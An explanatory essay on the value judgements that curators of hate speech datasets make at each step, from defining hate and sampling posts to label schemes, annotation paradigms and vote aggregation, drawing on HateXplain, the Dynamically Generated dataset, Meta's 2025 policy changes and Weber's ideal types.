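# Documenting the value judgements of people who build hate speech datasets

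## What is a hate speech dataset, and what would its makers document about themselves?

A hate speech dataset is a collection of texts, usually social media posts, that people have labelled as hateful or not, sometimes with finer categories in between. Researchers use them to train and test classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new texts. Some labels depend more on the definition of hate speech than on the text. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) gives the example "white men are trash", which is hate speech only if the definition allows a historically dominant group to be a target.

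Published datasets differ on whether abuse of groups such as men or white people can count as hate. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, present a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a smaller social network. Their list of possible target groups includes men, Caucasians and heterosexuals alongside women, Muslims, refugees and others. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, present the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset, with about 41,000 entries, and declare men, white people and heterosexuals "out-of-scope" for hate. Their rules therefore prevent the sentence about white men from being labelled hate. In HateXplain it could be labelled hate, though it might instead go in that dataset's "offensive" class.

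Either choice is defensible. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, a guide to writing definitions, point out that hateful sentences can do far more damage to groups without power than to groups that control the narrative. They also note that the law, in the Netherlands for example, does not always draw this distinction. Their guide allows a middle position, in which the definition excludes insults to a dominant group but includes calls for violence against it.

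### From a definition to a classifier

A dataset's curators are the researchers who define the categories, select the texts, write the guidelines and decide how to combine the labels. Annotators label the individual texts. HateXplain shows how the two groups usually divide the work.

The curators begin by defining hate speech. Mathew and colleagues adopted three classes (hate, offensive and normal) from an earlier dataset, because many messages offend without amounting to hate speech. Their examples include words common in rap lyrics.

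The curators then collect texts. Hate speech is rare enough that a random sample would contain little of it, so many curators search for it with keywords. HateXplain's curators merged three existing word lists and used them to filter a random one per cent of tweets from January 2019 to June 2020. Its Gab posts came from an earlier collection. The curators removed duplicates and posts with links, pictures or videos, which might carry information that annotators could not see.

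The annotation guidelines come next, and they tell annotators what each label means. The HateXplain guidelines defined each category and gave worked examples. The curators recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and 621 people took part in a pilot. The curators kept the 253 who classified posts accurately. Judging accuracy requires a right answer, presumably the curators' own, so even this screening brought some of their view of hate speech into the labels.

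Three annotators then labelled each post, and the curators combined the labels by majority vote, a step known as aggregation. They left 919 posts out of their analysis because all three annotators had chosen different classes. The annotators often disagreed on the rest too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.46. Mathew and colleagues describe this as much higher than in other hate speech datasets. Many posts must therefore have a final label that one annotator disagreed with, and the label alone does not show this.

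The curators counted a group as the target of a post if two of the three annotators had picked it, and kept the group in the dataset's final list only if it appeared in at least 100 posts. Ten groups met that threshold, including Caucasians but not men or heterosexuals, so the curators' broad initial list had less effect than it might suggest.

The next step is training, which adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Training uses only the texts and labels, not the definition, the guidelines or the reasons for either. (A large language model can also classify texts from a written definition without such training, but its users still need a labelled dataset to test how well it does.) The last step is deployment, such as when a platform uses the classifier to flag posts for its moderators.

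The people who train and deploy a classifier may never have met the curators of its training data. HateXplain is public, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) uses it to train and test a new model, about five years after its release. Curators also use existing datasets to build new ones. Before gathering their own data, Vidgen and colleagues trained a first classifier on eleven earlier datasets with 468,928 entries in total.

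They built their own dataset quite differently from HateXplain. Over four rounds, twenty trained annotators wrote the texts themselves, each time trying to trick the latest version of the classifier. Two experts in online hate oversaw the work. The team revised the guidelines after every round, as annotators asked for more detail, and had expert annotators decide disputed entries. The team thus returned to definition, collection and labelling in each round, and the roles of curator and annotator were less distinct than in HateXplain.

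### Curators and annotators

The distinction between curators and annotators still matters because they have different powers. The rules of the Dynamically Generated dataset gave annotators no way to record a belief that contempt for men is hate speech. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of how workers label images for computer vision, describes this kind of control as a top-down allocation of meanings, which annotation then stabilises. It proposes that documentation should state whose rationale lies behind the categories. Even a curator who asks annotators for their own opinions chooses the texts, the question and the annotators.

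Much of the research on subjectivity in hate speech data has nonetheless looked at annotators. *Hate Speech Criteria*, by Khurana and colleagues, summarises studies which found that annotators' language, age, education and expertise affect their labels, and that making annotators aware of their racial bias can reduce it. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) used prompts and follow-up interviews to draw out how annotators' social positions and experiences shape their labels.

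Curators have had less attention. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe that the influence of researchers' own backgrounds "remains largely overlooked" in language technology, although researchers in other fields often discuss it. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), a paper on computer vision, criticizes machine learning as a whole for having no documented culture of reflexivity about the values in its work.

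### Values, frames of reference and reflexivity

A value judgement is a decision that depends on what someone considers good, bad, harmful or important, and not on facts alone. A curator could count how often people on Gab insult men, but deciding whether those insults belong in the same category as insults to a persecuted minority requires a value judgement.

In practice, value judgements come mixed with factual claims. The argument for leaving dominant groups out of a definition of hate speech rests partly on a claim about consequences, which evidence could strengthen or weaken. It also rests on the view that the definition should depend on consequences. Someone who thinks hate speech is wrong because it demeans people for what they are could accept the claim about consequences and still count "white men are trash" as hate speech.

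A curator's frame of reference is the set of standards through which they view hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) lists values, cultural norms, historical perspectives, laws and platforms' moderation guidelines among these standards. Differences in law alone can lead to different datasets. Belgian criminal law treats language as a characteristic that can define a protected group and Dutch law does not, so abuse of people for the language they speak could be labelled hate speech in a dataset built for the Belgian authorities but not in one built for the Dutch authorities.

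The curators of another collection, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, started from the legal definition of hate crimes in the United States and included "power-dominant groups" among the possible targets. The United Nations definition, which *Subjective Isms?* (2024) quotes, covers attacks on a person or group "on the basis of who they are", and that wording sets no condition about power. The choice of definition also depends on its purpose, since a platform that wants to keep its users safe may need a broader one than a prosecutor who can act only on punishable speech. Frames of reference also change over time. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech.

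Positionality describes the researcher more than the project. Santy and colleagues define it as the perspectives people hold as a result of their demographics, identity and life experiences. They imagine a researcher born in the United States who builds a detector of toxic language, starting with American English. The tool may miss "presstitute", a term of abuse for journalists in India. The researcher never decided that Indian insults matter less, whereas a curator who excludes men and white people has to write that into the rules. Unlike positionality, a frame of reference is also partly a choice, since a Belgian curator can build a dataset around Dutch law.

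*Reflexivity in quantitative research* (Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall, 2023) describes reflexivity as examining one's own assumptions, beliefs and judgements and thinking critically about how they influence the research. The paper defines positionality as what researchers know and believe, and reflexivity as what they do with that knowledge. It also distinguishes reflexivity from reflection, which often happens after the research and typically turns up details the researchers missed. Reflexivity happens before, during and after the research, so it can still change the result. For example, a curator might notice, before collecting any posts, that every word on her search list is a slur against a group she already thinks of as a victim. She could then widen the list, or keep it and write down why.

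Reflexivity comes from qualitative research, where scholars interpret interviews and observations. *Good, bad, different or something else?*, a review of what qualitative researchers count as quality, finds that they value reflexivity both as a check on bias and as an extension of transparency. Jamieson and colleagues, who are quantitative researchers, argue that their own field needs it just as much, because every step from the research question to the interpretation involves a choice that another researcher might make differently.

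### What reflexive documentation adds

Reflexive documentation is a published account of a dataset's value-laden decisions, the alternatives its curators rejected and the frame of reference behind their choices. The term has been used in computer vision, where Miceli, Yang and colleagues did fieldwork at two data processing companies for *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021). They report that the discretionary decisions behind industrial image data remain widely undocumented. They call reflexivity a precondition for documentation and say the resulting documents can help expose the "contexts, relations, routines, and power structures" that shape data.

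Most dataset papers already describe their data in some way, and the Dynamically Generated dataset shows how much a careful description can contain without being reflexive. The notes that accompany the download, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), explain each column of the table, the differences between versions and the codes for target groups. The paper adds a data statement, a structured description of a language dataset. It records that all the texts are in English, gives the reason, and reports that of the twenty annotators, 65% were female, 60% were British and 70% identified as ethnically white. The team also published its annotation guidelines, which is unusual. *DEFVERIFY*, by Khurana and colleagues, examined six widely used datasets, and this was the only one whose guidelines it could take into account.

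Neither the data statement nor the paper's section on targets gives a reason for excluding men, white people and heterosexuals. A reader can infer a principle from the paper's statement that hate can target "any vulnerable, marginalized or discriminated-against group". In a reflexive account, the curators would defend that principle against the obvious alternatives of counting every group, or counting dominant groups only when someone calls for violence against them. They would also say whether the principle came from a law, a platform's rules, a body of scholarship or their own convictions.

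Some papers now carry a positionality statement, in which the authors describe their social position. To be useful here, such a statement would have to connect that position to a decision. *Label from Somewhere* acknowledges that its team approached crowd work mainly from an academic perspective. It also reports that several members identify as women and most as white, and that this shaped how they considered fairness, reflexivity and pluralism. If the curators of a hate speech dataset described themselves the same way, a reader would learn something about them, but not how they would label "white men are trash", since white women disagree about that as much as anyone.

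Wang and colleagues applied these ideas to hate speech data in 2025. They surveyed 135 datasets and used Max Weber's concept of the ideal type to argue that no single definition can fully capture hate speech. They concluded that curators should examine their value judgements and frames of reference throughout the work and publish them. They expect this to make datasets more transparent.

The proposal raises three separate questions. The first is whether curators could avoid these judgements by deferring to a statute or to a large enough crowd of annotators. The second is whether disclosure is the right response if the judgements are unavoidable, since researchers could instead try to agree on a common framework, as some earlier surveys of the field recommended. The third is whether disclosure helps the people whose posts a platform removes, since they have to deal with the classifier, while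 a frank account of the curators' reasons describes the dataset. Whether that account makes the classifier easier to understand depends on how closely the classifier's behaviour follows the curators' definition, which researchers have begun to test.

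## At which steps do curators make value judgements?

A curator who copies a definition from a statute or lets a crowd of annotators decide still makes value judgements, because she chooses the statute or the crowd, and the posts the crowd reads. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides the work into seven steps, from defining hate to combining the labels, and notes that curators can take them in any order because the choices overlap. Most of the value judgements come in five places: the definition, the collection of posts, the structure of the labels, the annotation and the aggregation.

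### Definition

*Hate Speech Criteria*, by Khurana and colleagues, sets out five criteria for defining hate speech: the target groups, their dominance, the perpetrator's characteristics, the type of negative reference and the potential consequences.

The list of target groups defines which characteristics can make someone a victim of hate speech. Most lists include race, religion and sexual orientation, but curators disagree about others. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a study of cultural bias in hate speech data, describes two German datasets. DeTox covers attacks on people for their political attitudes, while GAHD includes "poor people" among its protected groups. Adding political attitudes protects party members from abuse, but it also means that some harsh political argument is labelled as hate.

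Under the dominance criterion, curators decide whether attacks on powerful groups count as hate speech. They can include all such attacks, none, or only severe ones such as calls for violence. Facebook (2018) faced a version of this decision when it considered treating gender differently from other characteristics. Its research had found that people see "boys are gross" as less severe than "the trans community is gross", yet its rules banned both. A looser rule for gender would have let people complain about men, but it might also have let through contempt for women.

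Perpetrator characteristics matter when the same words mean different things from different people. A curator might exempt people who joke about their own group or reclaim a slur, and might be stricter with a chief executive than with an ordinary user. Without an exemption, members of a group can lose posts they wrote for each other, but abusers can exploit the exemption by pretending to belong. Curators often have only the text, and Khurana and colleagues found no dataset whose definition took the perpetrator into account. Some curators do have rules about the speaker's purpose. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), which tests automated moderation on four English datasets, reports that in one, reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate count as non-hateful, while another has no stated rule.

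The fourth criterion, the type of negative reference, is the only one Khurana and colleagues make compulsory. The text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur that links the abuse to a target group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it isn't hate speech under this rule, even if the person belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur against that group would make it hate speech. The rule avoids labelling mere rudeness to an individual as hate speech, but it also excludes abuse from people who are careful never to mention the victim's group. A curator who can see the rest of a conversation may accept evidence from there instead.

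The potential consequences included in a definition of hate speech determine how serious a post must be to count. Most definitions cover incitement to violence or hatred, and curators can add incitement to discrimination or general insults to a group. A post can count without proof that the harm occurred. Insults are the hardest category to limit, since they range from a joke about women's shoes to a claim that a whole group is incompetent.

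Definitions also differ on intent. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces the definitions used with two well-known datasets. In the first, for a Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues, hate speech expresses hatred or "is intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult". In the second, for a collection of comments on Fox News stories, it "explicitly or implicitly threatens or demeans". A remark that demeans people by accident fits the second definition better than the first.

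Two mild, invented posts, "Women are hopeless at parking" and "White people can't cook", show how much these choices matter. The table compares two definitions. One comes from Khurana and colleagues, who turned Dutch criminal law into instructions for annotators. The other is an invented rule for a forum that wants to protect groups with less power.

| Criterion | Dutch law | Forum rule |
|---|---|---|
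| Target groups | Race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, disability | The same |
| Dominance | Makes no difference | Excludes dominant groups |
| Perpetrator | No exemption, but annotators note a political or artistic context | Exempts people who joke about their own group |
| Negative reference | Stereotype, group characteristic or slur | The same |
| Consequences | Incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination; insults to a group, except on grounds of gender | The same incitement; insults to any group the rule covers |
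| "Women are hopeless at parking" | Not hate | Hate, unless a woman wrote it |
| "White people can't cook" | Hate | Not hate |

If annotators accept that both posts are insults, the two definitions give opposite labels. Compared with the other definition, the forum rule adds protection for women and removes it for white people. People who want to tease women therefore lose some freedom to do so, while people who want to tease white people gain it. A Dutch judge might find both posts too trivial to punish, but Khurana and colleagues leave such questions to the courts.

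### Definitions borrowed from laws and platforms

In the Dutch column, insulting a group counts as hate speech when the group is defined by race or religion, but not when it is defined by gender. Few curators would make this judgement unprompted, and Khurana and colleagues call the exclusion of gender debatable, but a curator who copies the law adopts it anyway. The curator also adopts the law's distinction between believers and beliefs, which protects the members of a religion but leaves ample room for attacks on the religion itself. Khurana and colleagues doubt that this distinction always makes sense, and give the hashtag #BanIslam as a case where an attack on a religion can clearly harm its followers.

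A curator who borrows a platform's policy also faces the problem that the company may change it. An archived copy of Meta's hate speech policy lists 25 dated revisions between May 2018 and February 2024. Meta rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025, according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025). Tracked changes in the new version, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, show what the company deleted and added.

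Meta's old policy banned calling people "freaks" or "abnormal" because of a protected characteristic. The new one permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", which Meta justifies by citing political and religious debate. Meta also deleted its ban on calling transgender people "it", and now lets users argue for gender-based limits on military, police and teaching jobs. It kept the same protected characteristics and still bans slurs and Holocaust denial. Other changes are harder to interpret. Meta removed "I hate" and "I don't like" from its examples of banned expressions, but still states in the policy's introduction that it removes expressions of contempt.

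Suppose a curator used Meta's rules in 2024 and labelled "Gay people are abnormal" as hate. Since January 2025, that label has no longer matched Meta's policy, so a classifier trained on her data would tend to flag posts that Meta now allows. She could relabel the posts, which would keep the dataset in line with Meta but withdraw a protection from gay people. Or she could keep the labels and state which version of the policy they follow, but the classifier would then continue to flag posts by people who hold such views on religious grounds. When she first used the policy, she didn't have to say whether she agreed with it, but now she has to decide whether to follow the change.

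How much work relabelling takes depends on how the policy changes. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) tested a classifier that can follow an edited policy. The researchers removed one group at a time (Trump voters, homeless people, or furries, who are fans of human-like animal characters) from the protected list and relabelled all 354 hateful test cases about that group as non-hateful. They could do this without rereading the cases because the whole group had lost protection. Meta exempted only certain insults, so someone would have to reread every post about gender or sexual orientation to relabel it.

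### Collection

Random sampling gives every post the same chance of entering a dataset, but annotators would spend nearly all their time on posts that are not hateful. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. Representative sampling can therefore require a great deal of labelling. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, drew representative samples across eight languages, and obtained 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets.

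Most curators can't afford that, so they look where they expect to find hate. Wang and colleagues describe three common methods. Keyword sampling searches for particular words or hashtags. Page-based sampling gathers comments left on chosen pages, forums or accounts. User-based sampling gathers posts by chosen users.

A keyword list limits which hate a dataset can contain. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping circles, one for hateful posts and one for posts that contain a listed word. The search finds only the hate in the overlap. It also returns harmless posts, such as one in which someone asks not to be called black because the word is only a colour. Annotators can sort these out later, but they never see hateful posts without a listed word. The search is likely to miss antisemitic conspiracy theories, which, as Wang and colleagues note, often rely on coded language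 and contain no slurs. Keyword lists therefore work best for groups whose abusers use well-known insults.

Whether a list has missed any hate also depends on how the curator defines hate. Rahman and colleagues' examples of missed hate are jibes at Republicans and at "Libs". A curator who followed the Dutch definition would not count either as hate, because its target groups do not include political affiliation.

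*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) shows how a search can narrow a collection. The researchers wanted German tweets about the refugee crisis and chose ten hashtags that people could use offensively, including #RefugeesNotWelcome and #Islamisierung. The search produced 13,766 tweets from early 2016. The researchers dropped #Pack ("vermin" or "lowlife") because it brought in hate about other subjects. They also removed duplicates, replies, tweets with links or pictures, and tweets they found hard to understand, which left 541. These choices suited a study of hostility to refugees, but the remaining tweets could provide little information about people who express that hostility without a hashtag.

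Page-based sampling can find hate that word lists would miss, but the curator has to guess who attracts it. Replies to women in politics will contain different abuse from replies to a police force. User-based sampling can fill a dataset with the habits of a few people, even when nobody intends it. In an early dataset by Waseem and Hovy, one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones, according to figures that Rahman and colleagues cite.

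Rahman and colleagues tried to select tweets without using keywords. They trained five kinds of model on five earlier datasets, ran them all on a large random sample of tweets, and kept every tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold. Annotators then labelled a random selection of these. About 14% were hateful, and the hate took more varied forms than in earlier datasets. However, the models learned what counts as hate from datasets built by earlier curators, so this method, known as pooling, passes on some of those curators' judgements. The team also tested active learning, in which a model starts from a few labelled examples and retrains as annotators label the posts it selects. Active learning found around 80% of the hateful posts at half the cost and depended less on old datasets, though someone still has to choose the first examples.

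### Label structure

The curator also decides what annotators can record. Another invented post, "Typical Muslim woman driver, holding everyone up", mocks someone for both religion and gender.

A binary scheme offers only "hate" and "not hate". For a post that abuses Muslim women, that label may be all a platform needs to decide whether to remove the post, but it doesn't record whether the abuse is sexist, anti-Muslim or both. An exclusive scheme has several categories but allows only one per post, so the annotator must choose between sexism and anti-Muslim hate. If most annotators choose anti-Muslim hate, anyone who uses the dataset to study sexism will undercount the abuse of Muslim women. Wang and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on such labels may be biased, because the scheme systematically underrepresents some identities.

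A multi-label scheme lets the annotator tick both religion and gender. But a post that expresses contempt for Muslim women in particular gets the same labels as one that insults Muslims in one sentence and women in the next.

In a hierarchical scheme, the annotator answers a general question before more specific ones. Almost all the hierarchical datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed begin with a yes-or-no question. An annotator who thinks the driving post is rude but not hateful will answer no and never reach the questions about religion and gender. Some curators avoid this by asking separate questions. In one dataset, annotators record directness, type of hostility, target, group and sentiment independently, so they can name the group even when they see no hostility. Recording the extra detail takes annotators more time.

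Exclusive categories are also a problem for posts with a single target. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018) describes a dataset of 80,000 tweets with the labels abusive, hateful, normal and spam. An advertisement that contains a slur could be both spam and hateful, but it can have only one label.

Other researchers may later simplify a dataset's labelling scheme, which is also a value judgement. For its yes-or-no tests, *To Jev or Not?* merged HateXplain's "offensive" class with "normal", so offensive posts counted as not hate. Merging "offensive" with "hate" instead would suit a platform that wants to spare its users insults, but would penalise people whose posts are rude but not hateful.

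### Annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and curators treat disagreement as information. A platform enforcing its rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions differ needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself, but they object to the common practice of not choosing between them, which produces labels that neither follow one standard nor represent a clear range of opinion.

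Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision with only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition, so the short definition alone did not improve agreement.

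Ross and colleagues had found much the same in a smaller survey, which also shows what effect a definition can have. They showed 56 people 20 of their German tweets and asked whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. They randomly assigned 25 participants to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 to see no definition.

Twitter's definition had its clearest effect on opinions about banning. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets on average, compared with 17.6% among those who did not. They called fewer tweets hate speech (32.6% against 40.3%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Average ratings of offensiveness were almost identical. Those who saw the definition also gave the same answer to the hate speech and banning questions in all but 18 of 500 cases, and Ross and colleagues conclude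 that these participants had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. The answers may have matched simply because the definition was a list of things users may not do, so anyone who judged that a tweet fitted it had already learned that Twitter banned such tweets.

Reading the definition did not consistently make participants agree more. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. Even the six researchers who first labelled the tweets, all familiar with published definitions, reached only 0.38. Readers therefore learn less about the labels from a curator's one-paragraph definition than they might expect, because annotators may have filled the gaps with their own opinions.

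Detailed guidelines make annotators more likely to apply the curators' view. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in such guidelines because other people can read and challenge them. They also warn that curators who write guidelines without involving marginalised people may disregard those people's views.

Descriptive annotation leaves the decision to the annotators the curators recruit. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A pool with few Black annotators could therefore lead to a classifier that flags harmless posts by Black users. Curators can instead recruit the people targeted, as one team did when it asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. This gives the targets more say than bystanders or the people who wrote the posts. Representing a whole population is much harder and may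 take dozens or hundreds of annotators per post. Röttger and colleagues describe one study that used 641 annotators and could cover only 15 texts.

When curators choose whether annotators should apply a set policy or their own opinions, they make a value judgement about who should have the authority to decide what is hateful. A dataset's purpose rules out some options, since nobody can learn how opinions vary from annotators who have to suppress theirs, but it doesn't always settle the choice. For example, a platform could reasonably train its classifier on its own policy or on what its users find hateful. Using the policy leaves the company in charge, while using the users' labels gives weight to their opinions, including any prejudices they share.

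Curators can also combine the approaches. Khurana and colleagues suggest a study of which groups people regard as possible victims of hate speech. The guidelines would define every criterion except the target groups, and annotators would answer a separate question for each criterion. Their separate answers would show whether they thought the group could not be a victim or found the abuse too mild.

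### Aggregation

Suppose five annotators read a post, and two of them call it hate. Curators who use a majority vote would label the post "not hate", while curators who require only two votes would label it "hate". Others might drop the post because the annotators disagree, or keep the distribution of votes and record 0.4 as the share who called it hate.

Curators have used all four rules. The most common is a majority vote, which treats every annotator as equally able to recognise hate. That is a reasonable default, but if the two who said "hate" were the only members of the group under attack, it discards the opinions of the people best placed to notice a subtle insult. A two-vote rule would keep their labels, but it would also let two unusually sensitive annotators overrule three others, and some people would lose harmless posts as a result. Wang and colleagues list *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*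 (2021), a collection of comments from a German newspaper's website, among the datasets that use a threshold of this kind.

Dropping disputed posts leaves a dataset in which every label has unanimous support. A classifier trained on it learns only from easy cases, and if the curators test it on the same kind of data, it will look more accurate than it would be on a real platform. This does the most harm to people who write, or are abused in, posts that are hard to judge.

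Keeping the proportion, 0.4, preserves the disagreement. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, trains on proportions like this. In Bhandari's example, a text that 3 of 10 annotators find toxic receives a score of 0.3. Ross and colleagues also suggest averaging several labels, but caution that this does not make the original answers more reliable. A proportion leaves the decision to whoever uses the classifier, because a platform must still choose the score at which it removes a post. It also doesn't show which annotators said "hate", so two members of the target group count the same as two people who misread the post.

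The choice of rule depends partly on the earlier choice between paradigms. Röttger and colleagues argue that reducing descriptive labels to a single answer defeats the purpose of collecting them. Under prescriptive annotation, a split vote suggests that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, so curators can hold a meeting or ask an expert to decide. If an expert decides, that person's view of hate determines the label for the hardest posts.

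Curators can also publish more than one set of labels for the same posts. *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of English, Greek and French posts, recruited 18 annotators from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety, or from among their collaborators. The researchers classed a post as borderline if the annotators disagreed or any of them chose "unsure". They prepared one set of labels that leans towards treating borderline posts as hate and another that leans towards treating them as not hate.

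## Why should curators examine and disclose these judgements?

The case for reflexive documentation rests on three premises: that curators cannot remove value judgements from a hate speech dataset, that these judgements affect what people conclude from the data, and that disclosure is the best way to deal with them. A critic can accept one premise and reject another. For example, they might agree that the judgements are unavoidable but think that curators should adopt the public's values instead of publishing their own.

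### Curators cannot remove the judgements

Wang and colleagues take their argument for this premise from Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology. In his 1904 essay *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber asked how research on society could be objective when researchers have values. He began with the fact that reality contains far more than anyone can describe. Even a single act of exchange has endless details and causes, and nothing in the events themselves marks some as worth studying. Weber concluded that researchers select what matters based on their values. This relation between a subject and a researcher's values is called value-relevance.

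A subject can be value-relevant, in Weber's sense, to people who disagree about whether it is good. His examples are prostitution, religion and money. Two curators might both collect examples of abuse against migrants, one because she wants platforms to remove it and the other because he fears they remove too much. Their values explain why they chose the subject, but they could still agree on every label. Weber also denied that choosing a subject for its value-relevance makes the result true only for the person who chose it. Once researchers have chosen a question and a set of concepts, the usual standards of evidence and logic apply, and a reader who rejects their ideals should still be able to accept a sound analysis.

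The concepts also involve selection. Weber called a concept such as "capitalism" or "the medieval city economy" an ideal type, which a researcher forms through the "one-sided accentuation of one or more points of view". The researcher exaggerates some features and leaves out others to form a consistent picture that no real case fully matches. The ideal type of the city economy is therefore not an average of medieval cities. A historian compares a particular city with it and learns from the differences. Scholars can build many ideal types of capitalism because they find different aspects of it significant, and Weber judged each by how well it helps explain real events.

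Wang and colleagues treat each definition of hate speech as an ideal type. A curator who builds her definition around slurs emphasises open insult and plays down coded hostility. If she rewrites it to cover conspiracy theories, she will neglect something else. On this view, no definition can be complete, and there could in principle be as many ideal types as there are datasets, each valid in its own context. But they can't all be assumed valid, because an ideal type can fail Weber's test. A definition that misses most of the abuse its curator set out to study is a poor one, however openly she explains it.

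They also borrow Weber's four ideal types of social action, which sort actions by what drives them:

- **Goal-rational** action is a calculated means to an end. A politician might attack immigrants to win votes.
- **Value-rational** action follows from a belief, whatever the consequences. Someone might condemn gay people on religious grounds.
- **Affectual** action comes from emotion. Two Wikipedia editors might start insulting each other in a dispute over an article.
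- **Traditional** action follows habit. In some communities, casual misogyny is simply how people talk.

The types overlap, and readers often can't tell from the words alone which one applies. For example, any of these speakers could say "They don't belong here." Wang and colleagues therefore use the types to interpret datasets and don't propose them as labels. They apply the types to PUBFIGS-L, a collection of tweets by 15 American public figures. Some of the hateful tweets in it could serve a political strategy, and others a religious belief. The dataset's separate category for personal abuse roughly matches affectual speech.

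The types are most useful for showing what a curator might overlook. A curator who shares a speaker's beliefs may not regard value-rational hate as hate, and one who grew up with a hateful habit may not notice it. Moderators can make the opposite mistake with affectual speech, taking an outburst in a quarrel for systematic hostility to a group.

Weber's essay supports this argument less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. Weber wrote that an ideal type "has no connection at all with value-judgments", and pointed out that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions. He also thought ideal types were poorly suited to classifying real cases as instances of a concept, which is what a hate speech dataset does with every post. If definitions of hate speech are ideal types, they are one-sided, but they aren't necessarily moral judgements.

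Another passage in the essay fits hate speech better. Weber observed that historians who set out to describe the "essence" of Christianity as a tool for comparison often end up describing what Christianity ought to be. At that point, he argued, they are professing a faith and no longer doing empirical science. Curators of hate speech data can hardly avoid doing something similar, because calling something hate speech already condemns it.

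### Hate speech as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, "bad" is thin because it condemns an act while giving little idea of what the act was. "Selfish" is thick because it usually condemns an act and applies only if someone put themselves ahead of others. "Hate speech" appears to be thick in the same way. According to the same encyclopedia's *Hate Speech*, the term identifies a class of expressions and also evaluates them negatively, as candidates for censure.

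A debate about rudeness shows why this matters for labels. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she is right, an evaluation can follow from a plain description, and a careful enough description of a post might settle whether it is hateful. Her critics pointed to words like "lewd", which carry values that many people reject. A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it lewd, because they don't share the sexual morality behind the word.

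Two curators can agree that "white men are trash" insults people for their race and sex, yet disagree about whether it is hate speech. Neither has misread the sentence, so describing it in more detail would not settle their disagreement.

Even if curators used only descriptive labels, such as "contains a slur" or "mentions a religion", they would still choose which features to record. Individual labels would be less controversial, and other people could combine them according to their own definitions. But some philosophers doubt that the descriptive part of a thick concept can stand alone, because only someone who understands the concept's evaluative point can apply it to new cases. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a list of examples of hate speech that includes monkey noises at football matches. An annotator who didn't understand why comparing Black players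 to monkeys degrades them would have no reason to group those noises with racial slurs rather than with other animal noises.

### Could curators agree on a shared framework?

Poletto and colleagues, who reviewed 64 hate speech datasets in 2021, called for shared frameworks and benchmarks. If every curator used one definition, researchers could compare results more easily, and the values of any single curator would matter less. Wang and colleagues think frameworks and tests should instead suit the purpose of each dataset and the concept behind it.

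A shared framework is possible, but whoever wrote it would have to make the value judgements for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who lists four bases for defining hate speech: the harm it causes, the words it uses, its connection to human dignity, and the ideas it conveys. The encyclopedia compares "Arabs out of France" with the politer "Only French Nationals should occupy France". A definition based on words might exclude both, since neither contains a slur. One based on ideas would treat them alike if they convey the same message. One based on harm could include only the first, if it was more likely to create an intimidating environment. Post concludes that any definition has to be justified by the results people want from it.

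Compromising between these definitions could be a sensible way for a committee to get people to cooperate, but Weber warned that a middle course is "not truer even by a hair's breadth" than the extremes.

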